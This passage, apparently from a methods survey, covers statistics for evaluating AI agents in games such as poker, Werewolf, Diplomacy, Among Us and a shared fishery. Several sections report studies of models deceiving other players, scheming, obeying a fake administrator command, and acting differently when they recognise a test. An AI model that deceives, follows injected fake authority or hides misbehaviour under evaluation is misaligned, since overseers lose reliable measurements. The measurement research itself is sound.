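2. The agent bluffs with probability 25% and checks (declines to bet) with probability 75%. The value function gives 9 chips after a bluff and 5 after a check, an average of 6. The agent bluffs, so the correction is 6 − 9 = −3.
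3. The agent ends the hand with a win of 10 chips. The corrected result is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2.

The full method also averages over the private cards that the agent could have held. The opponent cannot see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so one hand provides information about many. The average weights each possible set of cards by how likely the agent was to play the same way with them.

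At each step, the correction is the average value before the event minus the value after it. If the average is calculated with the true probabilities, the corrections average zero even when the value function is poor. A poor value function therefore reduces the variance less, or may increase it, but does not favour either player. To use AIVAT fully, researchers need the probabilities of the cards and of at least one player's choices, but not the opponent's strategy.

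In a tiny game called Leduc hold'em, with players that matched the value function almost perfectly, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 99.8% while knowing only one player's strategy. When one player instead called or raised at random, the cut was between 48% and 75%. Savings in full-size two-player no-limit Texas hold'em have been large:

| Source | Players | Hands saved |
|---|---|---|
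| Burch and colleagues | Poker programs | 1 hand does the work of 10 |
| *DeepStack* | Program against professionals | 1 does the work of 44 |
| *GTO Wizard Benchmark* | Language models against a poker program | 1 does the work of 10 |
| *PokerSkill* | Language models against the same program | 1 does the work of 30 |

The second row comes from *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), in which a program played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Its uncorrected lead was just over four standard errors from zero. With AIVAT, the estimated lead was almost the same but more than 20 standard errors from zero.

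The savings matter because current models are expensive to test. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, spent $1,915 and 636 hours of running time on 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In *PokerSkill* (2026), 5,000 corrected hands are as precise as about 150,000 raw ones, which would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each configuration. Even corrected results can be too close to rank. GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, with reported uncertainties of 3 and 3.7. (The big blind is a forced opening bet.)

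Researchers can also cheat with AIVAT by choosing the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus. One value function gave overwhelming evidence that Pluribus had won, and another gave equally strong evidence that it had lost. A third made every player appear to win big, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Researchers should therefore fix the value function before the test, or update it using only earlier hands.

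### Did 80,000 hands settle the 2015 match?

In April and May 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals regard 5 big blinds per 100 hands as a sizable margin.

The university called the result a "statistical tie" in a statement (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Claudico project, also argued that the lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million in chips bet (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Doug Polk, one of the four players, replied, "I wouldn't say that's a tie," and thought the humans had the edge.

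Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If he used the usual two-sided test, the standard error was between about 4.7 and 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The lower end of the 95% interval would then be zero or slightly below, and the upper end between 18 and 20.

Polk's reading fits these numbers better. At the conventional significance level, the match did not rule out equal skill, but the result was much more compatible with a large human advantage than with a large advantage for Claudico. Calling the match a tie implies evidence that the sides were equal, and the match provided none. Sandholm's comparison with the total amount bet is irrelevant because that total does not measure how much the result could vary by chance.

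The match was weaker evidence about top professionals in general, because only four played. The duplicate design paired Polk with Jason Les and Dong Kim with Bjorn Li. Kim and Li together won 599,524 chips, 82% of the humans' lead, while Les lost to Claudico. Correcting for luck in the cards does not make up for having so few players.

A better correction might still have settled who was ahead among these players. If it had halved the remaining variance without changing the 9.16 margin, the humans' lead would have been at least 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 95% level.

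### Why free dialogue is harder to correct

The poker method needs a list of possible actions, the probability of each and an estimate of its value. In Werewolf, however, a player can say almost anything. Researchers with an open-weight model can calculate the probability of the exact speech it gave, but they cannot list every alternative speech and estimate how each would have changed the game.

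Researchers could correct for chance in the parts of the game with few options, such as votes and night actions. For speeches, they could ask the model for several fresh versions from the same point and score each one with a value function. The average score of the new versions minus the score of the real speech would still average zero, because all the speeches come from the same distribution. But each correction would need extra model calls, and it would reduce the number of games needed only if the value function could predict from a speech who was likely to win.

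Correcting for the deal alone would remove little of the variance in a game like Gao and colleagues' Werewolf. The correlation of 0.1 between games with the same seed suggests that the deal explains only about 10% of the variance in who wins. Most of the rest arises during play. For a study of deception, the value function would have to predict how often the agent deceives rather than who wins.

### Fixing the seat and replaying one moment

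Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, make promises and then move at the same time. Games are long and their results vary greatly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) reduced the variation by keeping more of the game constant. The model under test always played France, all six opponents ran on Devstral-Small, and play ended by 1925 on the game's calendar. Each model played 20 games.

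They also replaced the yes-or-no result with a score. A model earned points for each year it survived and each supply centre it held, and a winner received credit for the remaining years. The score distinguishes a narrow defeat from an early elimination. Larger models generally scored higher, but many confidence intervals still overlapped.

These choices improve precision by limiting the claim to playing as France against one kind of opponent. Rotating through all seven powers would support a broader claim but require more games to measure performance as each power.

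For some questions, Duffy and colleagues replaced full games with their Critical State Analysis, which saves the position at an important moment and replays a single phase 30 to 120 times. This uses about one-eightieth of the tokens that the same number of full games would need. In one test, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to improve relations by a specified method. Each method had 20 trials. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake command from an administrator succeeded 31% of the time.

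Replaying a moment works well for measuring an immediate response, because it removes all variation from earlier in the game. It cannot show whether the response affects the rest of the game. Supporting a claim about persuasion in general would also require replaying many different positions.

### When to stop playing

Researchers can also save games by stopping once the answer is clear, but the usual tests are not valid if they do. Each extra look at the data, like an extra comparison, adds to the risk of finding a significant result by chance. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the risk of such a false alarm is about 14%, and with ten, about 19%. If researchers keep running games and checking the results indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

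Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard that checked an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly and stopped at the first favourable result. This produced false positives in 61% of cases where no difference existed. Early stopping also exaggerates real differences, because a study is most likely to stop when the estimate is too high by chance.

The 2015 poker match shows how stopping early could produce a stronger claim from less evidence. After 42,100 hands, the humans led by 626,892 chips, or 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands, a lead that Crowe (2015) described as statistically significant in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*. Over the remaining 37,900 hands, the humans won only 2.8 big blinds per 100, and the final result was not statistically significant at the 95% level.

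The simplest remedy is to choose the number of games in advance and play them all. A team that wants to check the results early can plan when to do so and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five evenly spaced checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5%. Stopping because the money has run out is harmless if the decision does not depend on the results.

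A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results after every game and stop whenever they like. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one after the same number of games. In the main version that Li and colleagues use, which is approximate in small samples, it is at least 55% wider.

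In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, such an interval would extend about 13 points either side of the 18.5-point difference after 200 seeds, so it would still exclude zero. If the difference had been 18.5 points from the start, they could have used a confidence sequence designed for a study of that size and stopped after about 100 seeds, with half as many games.

Combining confidence sequences with AIVAT can reduce the number of poker hands needed by far more. To estimate an agent's winnings to within one big blind per hand, Li and colleagues typically needed 74 times as many raw hands as corrected ones. With a stricter confidence sequence that is exact in small samples, the ratio was only 1.37. The width of the exact sequence depends on the largest possible win or loss, which in no-limit poker is enormous compared with the amount won or lost in a typical hand. A yes-or-no result, such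 as whether an agent deceived, has no such extremes, so the exact sequence is much more practical for deception tests.

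## Errors that more episodes do not remove

Running more episodes reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias, which is the gap between the value that unlimited episodes would give and the quantity that researchers want to know. If an AI judge mistakes a certain kind of honest remark for a lie, it will keep doing so however many episodes it reads. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so extra episodes cannot bring that error below the squared bias.

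### How labelling errors distort a rate

Suppose a judge labels each episode as deceptive or honest. Its sensitivity is the share of deceptive episodes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags by mistake. On average, it reports

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

If 2% of episodes are deceptive, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of honest ones, the observed rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%. This is more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flagged episodes are honest. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval typically extends about 5 points either side of 6.5%, so it still includes the true rate. With 10,000 episodes, it narrows to about 6% to 7%, which excludes the true rate and makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

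The same judge would understate a high rate, because missed lies would outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Here that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

For rare behaviour, false alarms matter much more than missed cases, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. In the example, if the judge caught every lie, the observed rate would rise from 6.5% to 6.9%. Cutting the judge's false-positive rate to 1% instead would lower the observed rate from 6.5% to 2.6%.

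Missed cases matter most when a judge finds no cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about 20% of the faults in agents handling transactions and reported none on one dataset. The paper concludes that a zero rate from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without human labels. If people have measured the judge's sensitivity as 20% on similar episodes, the rule of three still applies, but the upper bound is five times as high.

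### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula above for the true rate θ. With an observed rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate. But researchers have to estimate *s* and *f* from a calibration set, a collection of episodes that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error. For *n* games and a calibration set of *m*_H honest and *m*_D deceptive episodes, it is approximately

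√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*_H + θ² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*_D ) / (*s* − *f*).

With 1,000 games and 100 calibration episodes of each kind, the margin of error is about 5.9 points, so the corrected estimate of 2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0% to about 8%. Treating *s* and *f* as known would understate the margin as 2 points. Unlimited games would reduce the margin only to 5.6 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 honest calibration episodes.

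People would have to label about 3,100 honest episodes to get the margin down to 1 point. If they instead labelled 3,100 randomly chosen episodes and ignored the judge, the margin would be about half a point, so for a behaviour this rare, the corrected judge is worse than no judge. The judge can still save work as a filter. In 1,000 games, people could read the 65 or so flagged episodes, confirm about 16 real cases, and check a sample of the rest for the few that the judge missed.

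The formula also assumes independent episodes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to handle clusters in a study where a judge decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) to reflect the size of the calibration set, and applied the correction. In a deception study, games or partners would take the place of papers.

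### A judge that treats two models differently

Suppose a judge catches a share *s* of deceptive episodes and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest ones. If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the judge's errors multiply the difference between the models' deception rates by *s* − *f*, which shrinks the difference but does not reverse it. The error rates may differ between models, however, because one model may lie in a way that the judge recognises more easily. For example, suppose two models both deceive in 20% of episodes, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes for both. If it catches 80% of the first model's deception and 50% of the second's, it reports deception rates of 20% and 14%. A study with about 600 episodes per model would then have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two models that deceive equally often.

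*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting both models with one calibration set can make this worse. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it magnifies any mismatch when the judge is poor. In one test, a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and *s* − *f* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. For one biology comparison, a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

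Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model. Researchers can then use another estimator, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their noise, much as a control variate does. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals stayed close to 95% coverage even with poor judges. But PPI++ needs human labels for every model in the comparison.

### What win rates and detectors leave out

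Even perfect labels can measure the wrong thing. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models in 8,718 games of *Among Us* to see whether winning reflects deception. Before and after each meeting, every player estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score was how much the meeting lowered the crew's suspicion of it.

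In 6,798 games between different models, ratings based on crew wins correlated at 0.81 with accuracy in identifying impostors. Impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the deception score and 0.47 with a score for killing crewmates and surviving. Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill ratings did no better, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.17. An impostor can win by killing efficiently or by avoiding the vote until time runs out, so a high rating is weak evidence that it deceived anyone. Milkowski and Weninger also found that the amount of deception did not predict who won.

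Mirakhor's claim that the ratings miss impostor deception "entirely" is too strong, because the correlation comes from only 20 models and its 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. Narrowing the interval would take more models rather than more games.

The deception score can also understate how much an impostor's lies help it. When each model played against copies of itself, meetings on average increased the crew's suspicion of the impostor for all 21 models. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won without successfully deceiving anyone. But crewmates share evidence in meetings, which should raise suspicion of the real impostor even when its lies help. Researchers could isolate the effect of the lies by replaying the same meeting with the impostor silent.

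*Hidden in Plain Text* measures deception even less directly. It compares 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript without the roles and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of readings of the AI games and 58.6% of readings of the human games. The paper takes this as evidence that the AI agents deceive better than people.

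The sample cannot support that conclusion. The detector read each game up to the end of each day, so the 111 AI readings and 87 human readings come from 63 games. At the end of day two, when every game was still included, the gap was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25. The human games also had slightly fewer players, so a random guess was 2.5 points more likely to succeed in them. The paper describes the result as consistent across game days, but in the few games that reached day four, the detector did better on the AI games, at 78% against 62.5%.

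More games would increase the sample size but would not fix the problems with comparing AI and human games. Measuring deception by the detector's mistakes assumes that the detector handles both kinds of transcript equally well and that the mafia's lies cause its mistakes. The AI games averaged roughly 30,000 words each and the human games about 430. The detector may do worse on long transcripts, or better on one style than the other. It could also pick the wrong player because an innocent one sounds suspicious. Asking people to read both sets, or comparing games of similar length, would test the first assumption.

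### How prompts and scenarios change the rate

A single sentence in the prompt can change a deception rate more than any plausible sampling error. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that does not have to share it. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room. The prompt tells it that this knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, but does not tell it to deceive.

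Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times per condition. In the basic version, GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 90% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which agent it was. The rates fell to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18% for Claude Opus 5, but stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. In a separate variation, telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the rate by more than ten points only for Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%.

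For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 95% Wilson intervals are 78% to 96% with the first prompt and 0% to 7% with the second. Each is a reasonable estimate of how often the model deceives under that prompt, but not of how often it deceives in general.

The deception rate also depends on how deception is defined. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it stays silent or endorses a plan that sends someone into the death room. This category accounts for 69% of Grok 4.6's runs, so a definition limited to more active deception would cut its rate from 100% to 31%. A panel of three AI judges labeled the runs, and people checked only 24 of them. The people agreed with the panel on whether a run was deceptive, honest or mixed about 91% of the time, but with so few runs, the interval around that figure is roughly 74% to 98%. Labeling errors of this size could not explain a fall from 90% to 0% unless the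 new prompt also changed how the judges read the messages.

Permission to lie has a smaller effect. In Bhandary and colleagues' game of industry and armies, 44% of announcements were false when the prompt did not permit lying and 65% when it did. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents bid for work, permission made the agents' messages more deceptive but did not help them win.

Removing every mention of deception from the prompt does not make a test neutral either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated settlement. The agents had goals in story form and could talk freely, and no prompt referred to deception or strategy. Among agents with compatible goals, 28.65% of messages were still deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents and 19.31% in groups with a mixture of goals.

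The competing agents talked less and hoarded resources. When they planned to mislead the others, they mostly did so by withholding information, which a classifier of messages cannot detect, so the study does not show that competition makes agents more honest. Across the three kinds of group, 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message. Among the agents with compatible goals, unplanned deception was about four times as common as planned deception, so some of their false messages may have been mistakes or changes of mind. The study's 6,000 observations are single rounds by agents that shared a simulation, so its effective sample size is smaller than 6,000.

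These results challenge earlier findings that most deception by AI agents is planned. In *When Agents Lie*, over 90% of broken announcements were premeditated in the conditions with the most deception, although the figure was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma. But agents in that study had to make an announcement in every round, so they could not plan to deceive by staying silent.

A claim about a model's general behaviour needs a sample of prompts and scenarios as well as a sample of games, because more games cannot make up for too few wordings. If a model's deception rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between reasonable wordings, the standard error of its estimated average rate across such wordings is at least 20 points with one wording and at least about 6 with ten. Researchers should choose the wordings before seeing any results and report the rate for each one separately.

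### Weak elicitation and searches for a behaviour

Elicitation means setting up a test so that a model shows what it can do. If this is done poorly, a model may look unable to deceive when it only misunderstood the rules or lost track of the game. Before Mirakhor improved the *Among Us* software, impostors sometimes confessed to killings or could not produce a usable alibi. The new software gave each impostor a cover story and a choice of three lies, and rejected statements that exposed the impostor. Deceptive alibis appeared in 54.6% of impostors' remarks with the check on statements, compared with 17.8% in the baseline.

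The higher figure is better evidence of what the models can do with help, which strong elicitation is suited to measuring. Because the software supplied the lies, the figure is not a better estimate of how often the models would lie on their own. Estimating that propensity requires testing them with the instructions and tools they would have in ordinary use.

Scheming rates can differ greatly depending on the prompt. In a study of scheming in four realistic settings, which Elstner summarises on the Alignment Forum, agents almost never schemed under ordinary conditions. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Prompt passages that the researchers designed to encourage scheming could produce high rates, but passages from real agent products rarely did.

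Searching for situations that bring out a behaviour creates a similar problem. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a system that selects or writes games to elicit a chosen behaviour, changes their rules, opponents or instructions, and discards designs that fail its checks. In the deception scenarios that remained, five models attempted deception in 54.8% of episodes. This figure does not estimate their ordinary rate of deception, because the system chose the scenarios for their opportunities to deceive. The study also excluded Claude models because they refused to take part.

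A comparison with unmodified games is more informative. In the 12 deception scenarios that had an unmodified version, the rate was 5.9 points higher with the system's changes (interval −4.5 to +17.6), so the study does not establish that the changes increased deception. Gu and colleagues also warn that a model may show a behaviour, or fail to show it, because it misread the rules. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff, wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and acted on that belief.

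Researchers can create the same bias by hand if they try many prompts and report the most striking result. Suppose a model deceives in 30% of games whatever the prompt, and a team plays ten games with each of 20 prompts. There is a 62% chance that at least one prompt will show a rate of 60% or more. Fresh games with that prompt would show that its high rate was luck. But if the prompts really differ, fresh games will confirm the high rate, which still describes only the most extreme of the 20. Readers need to know how many prompts the team tried and the results for the others.

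### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test episodes and is always honest in those, but deceives in 10% of the rest, the measured deception rate will be 2%. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 10%.

Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough, because it may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models and found in each an internal signal that separated test questions from ordinary user requests. The signal was imperfect, and it may partly reflect differences in topic and style, since the tests were standard benchmarks and the requests were real chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely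 predicted which answers did.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

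The direction of this bias is less clear in games. Casey and colleagues argue that a model should deceive less if it suspects it is being tested, so their measured rates of deception would be too low. But they acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously in an obvious game, which would make the rates higher than in real use. No number of Four Bridges runs can separate these effects. Giving agents the same choice in a realistic work task would be a better test.

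### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, design and analysis plan before collecting data, so that readers can see whether the researchers changed them afterwards. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, preregistered a study of eight models in simple two-player games. In the standard version, the model chose one of two actions and sent the other player a message before that player chose. A trial counted as deceptive if the message stated the opposite of the model's choice. The standard prompt did not mention deception.

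Taylor and Bergen calculated that they needed 138 trials per condition for 80% power to detect a moderate difference, such as 20% versus 33%, with a one-sided test. They ran 144 and disclosed the change. The extra trials let them use each of the 48 orderings of the instructions and options three times, so no result depended on a single order.

A person classified the messages in random order, without knowing the model's action or the condition, and GPT-4o mini classified them separately. The two disagreed on 582 of 5,760 trials, which a second person then labelled. The second person agreed with the first on 429 of these, so using GPT-4o mini's labels alone would have meant a different label in about 7% of all trials.

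The main predictions held fairly well. Five of the eight models deceived significantly more in a competitive game than in one where all payoffs were zero. Claude Opus, for example, deceived in 32 of 144 trials in the competitive game, compared with 4 in the zero-payoff game. Five models also deceived more when the message came before the other player's choice and could influence it. Models were also predicted to deceive more in the competitive game than in a cooperative one, but only one did so significantly. Because the plan included this comparison, the weak result is reported alongside the strong ones.

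A preregistered paper can still overstate its results. The abstract says that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, but only one of three correlations with a mathematics test was significant. That correlation was based on seven models and had a *p*-value of 0.028, which would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The discussion section more accurately calls this evidence weak.

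A fixed plan also does not make the games more realistic or the prompts more varied. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced GPT-4 Turbo's deceptive trials from 23 to 0, but Llama 3 70b's only from 71 to 58. Both the level of deception and the gap between models depended on that sentence, even though the study had a careful plan and enough trials.

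## Attempts to repeat published agent results

Researchers can repeat a study in three ways, and each tests something different:

- They can re-run the original code on the saved transcripts or with the same seeds. This finds errors in the calculations and gaps in the documentation. For WOLF, it could show which of the two statement counts is right.
- They can play new episodes with the same configuration. This shows how much luck affected the first result. When Gao and colleagues repeated a Werewolf condition under heavier server load, for example, the good side's win rate was 30% instead of 39%.
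- They can change the model, the prompt or the rules. This shows how widely a result applies, and a different outcome does not mean that the original study was wrong.

With hosted models, the second kind can be hard to tell from the third, because the provider may have updated or withdrawn the original model.

Even an exact repetition of a study gives a somewhat different estimate when it uses new episodes. If two studies have the same design and size, the second estimate falls outside the first one's 95% interval about 17% of the time, because both contain sampling error. If the original difference was only just significant and equals the true difference, an identical study has about a 50% chance of reaching significance. It is therefore better to test whether the two results differ than to check whether both were significant.

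### Ten runs of one learning algorithm

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, faced these problems before language-model agents existed. Each run trains a new agent from scratch, and the seed sets its starting point and other random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, changing only the seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a *t* test averaged over the course of training gave a *p*-value of 0.0016.

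The experiment shows that two averages of five runs can be badly misleading, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other would typically give a *p*-value below 0.01, even if the runs differed only by chance.

Results depended on the code as well as the random seeds. Three public versions of TRPO, with the same size of neural network, earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so chance cannot explain the gap between the first and the last, and running more seeds would only have made the estimate of that gap more precise.

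Later papers gave better statistical advice. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and explains how to choose the number with a power calculation. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (a different team from WOLF's) proposed reporting the average of the middle half of the runs, with a bootstrap interval. With this method, several well-known improvements on Atari games disappeared or reversed, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends also showing the spread of individual runs, because the interval around the average can be narrow even when single agents differ widely.

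The number of runs has changed less consistently. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, concludes that reliable bootstrap intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. *CRAX* (2026) used a fast simulator to train every algorithm with 20 seeds. On average, the 95% margin of error was about 90% of the score with two seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99, and adds that almost nobody runs that many.

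### A fishery shared by five agents

Early multi-agent tests of language models used similarly few runs. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource, and ran each model five times per scenario. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adapted GovSim and still used five runs per condition.

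In GovSim's best-known scenario, agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Every month, they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. A group survives if the lake lasts 12 months. Each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely if the lake starts full.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models. They first had to update old software and repair broken setup files, which the original team later fixed too. They could afford only three runs per model. They also repeated a test of universalization, Piatti and colleagues' term for asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The table compares some of the results, given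 as the average total catch per agent in tons.

| Model and prompt | Survived, original | Survived, repetition | Catch, original | Catch, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, standard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 108.8 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, universalization | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 78.7 | 74.1 |
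| GPT-3.5, universalization | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 41.9 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, universalization | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 61.6 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B, universalization | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 42.8 | 51.3 |

With the standard prompt, all eight models had the same outcome as in the original. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived every run, and the other six collapsed within about two months. Adding the universalization sentence to the prompt also increased average survival time in both studies. Across the seven models that both teams tested with and without it, the average gain was 4.1 months in the original and 5.2 in the repetition.

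However, three runs are weak evidence about a survival rate. A model that survives 29% of the time has a 2.5% chance of surviving all three, so three successes in three runs give an exact two-sided 95% interval of 29% to 100%. If the model and code behaved the same in both studies, adding the original five successes raises the lower end to 63%.

Mostly because of cost, Curvo and colleagues also left out three models whose results were the hardest to repeat because they had varied between runs. In the original fishery, Claude-3 Opus survived in 60% of runs, Qwen-110B in 40% and GPT-4 in 20%. The eight models they did test had each survived either every original run or none. They also chose the fishery, the scenario in which models did best. In the original study, GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run but lasted exactly two months in all five runs when the resource was a pasture for sheep.

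### Differences hidden by pass and fail

Five agents who empty a 100-ton lake in the first month catch an average of 20 tons each, which is what the original paper reports for Llama-2-7B. The repetition also reports a collapse in the first month, but an average catch of 30 tons. That would total 150 tons, more than the lake held, so the repaired program probably recorded catches differently.

GPT-3.5 with universalization caught more than twice as much in the repetition as in the original study. The gap is almost six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The code or the hosted model may have changed. Llama-3-8B survived in one of five original runs and in all three repeat runs, but this apparent improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

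In the original GPT-3.5 runs, survival time had a mean of 8.0 months and a standard deviation of 4.9, but no run was close to that average. Three of the five runs were complete, and the figures fit the other two each collapsing after only two months.

Checking published numbers can reveal errors without new runs. Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents. Their fishery table compares the average catch with the newcomer, 81.0 tons, to a baseline of 108.8 tons that belongs to GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's baseline was 71.4 tons, so the group with the newcomer caught slightly more. Across all three scenarios, groups survived in 8 of 15 runs without the newcomer and 5 of 15 with it, a difference well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.46).

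### Three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models. Groups of five DeepSeek-V3 agents always survived, while groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run lasted 3 months, one lasted 4 and one lasted the full 12.

This combination may have been so unstable because the agents depleted the stock in the first month. If the GPT-4o-mini agents take 20 tons each that month and the DeepSeek agents take 10, 30 tons remain and the second month starts with 60. The agents can then take only 6 tons each without shrinking the stock further, so a little overfishing may cause a collapse. The average of 6.3 months is a poor summary of three such runs. One survival in three is compatible with any true survival rate from 1% to 91%, and measuring the rate to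 within 10 points would take about 85 runs.

The researchers conclude that strong models can persuade weaker ones to fish sustainably. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tons agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek agent raised the subject. But agents can talk only after the first catch, and by then the all-GPT-4o-mini groups had emptied the lake. Nobody knows whether agents in those groups would have restrained one another if they could have talked before the lake was empty. Limiting the first month's catch in every group would make it possible to compare them with the mixed groups.

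Stronger partners did not always prevent collapse. Groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek agents survived all three runs, but groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4-turbo agents collapsed within four months in all three. With three runs per group, even this complete difference gives a *p*-value no lower than 0.10.

### Which part of the prompt helped

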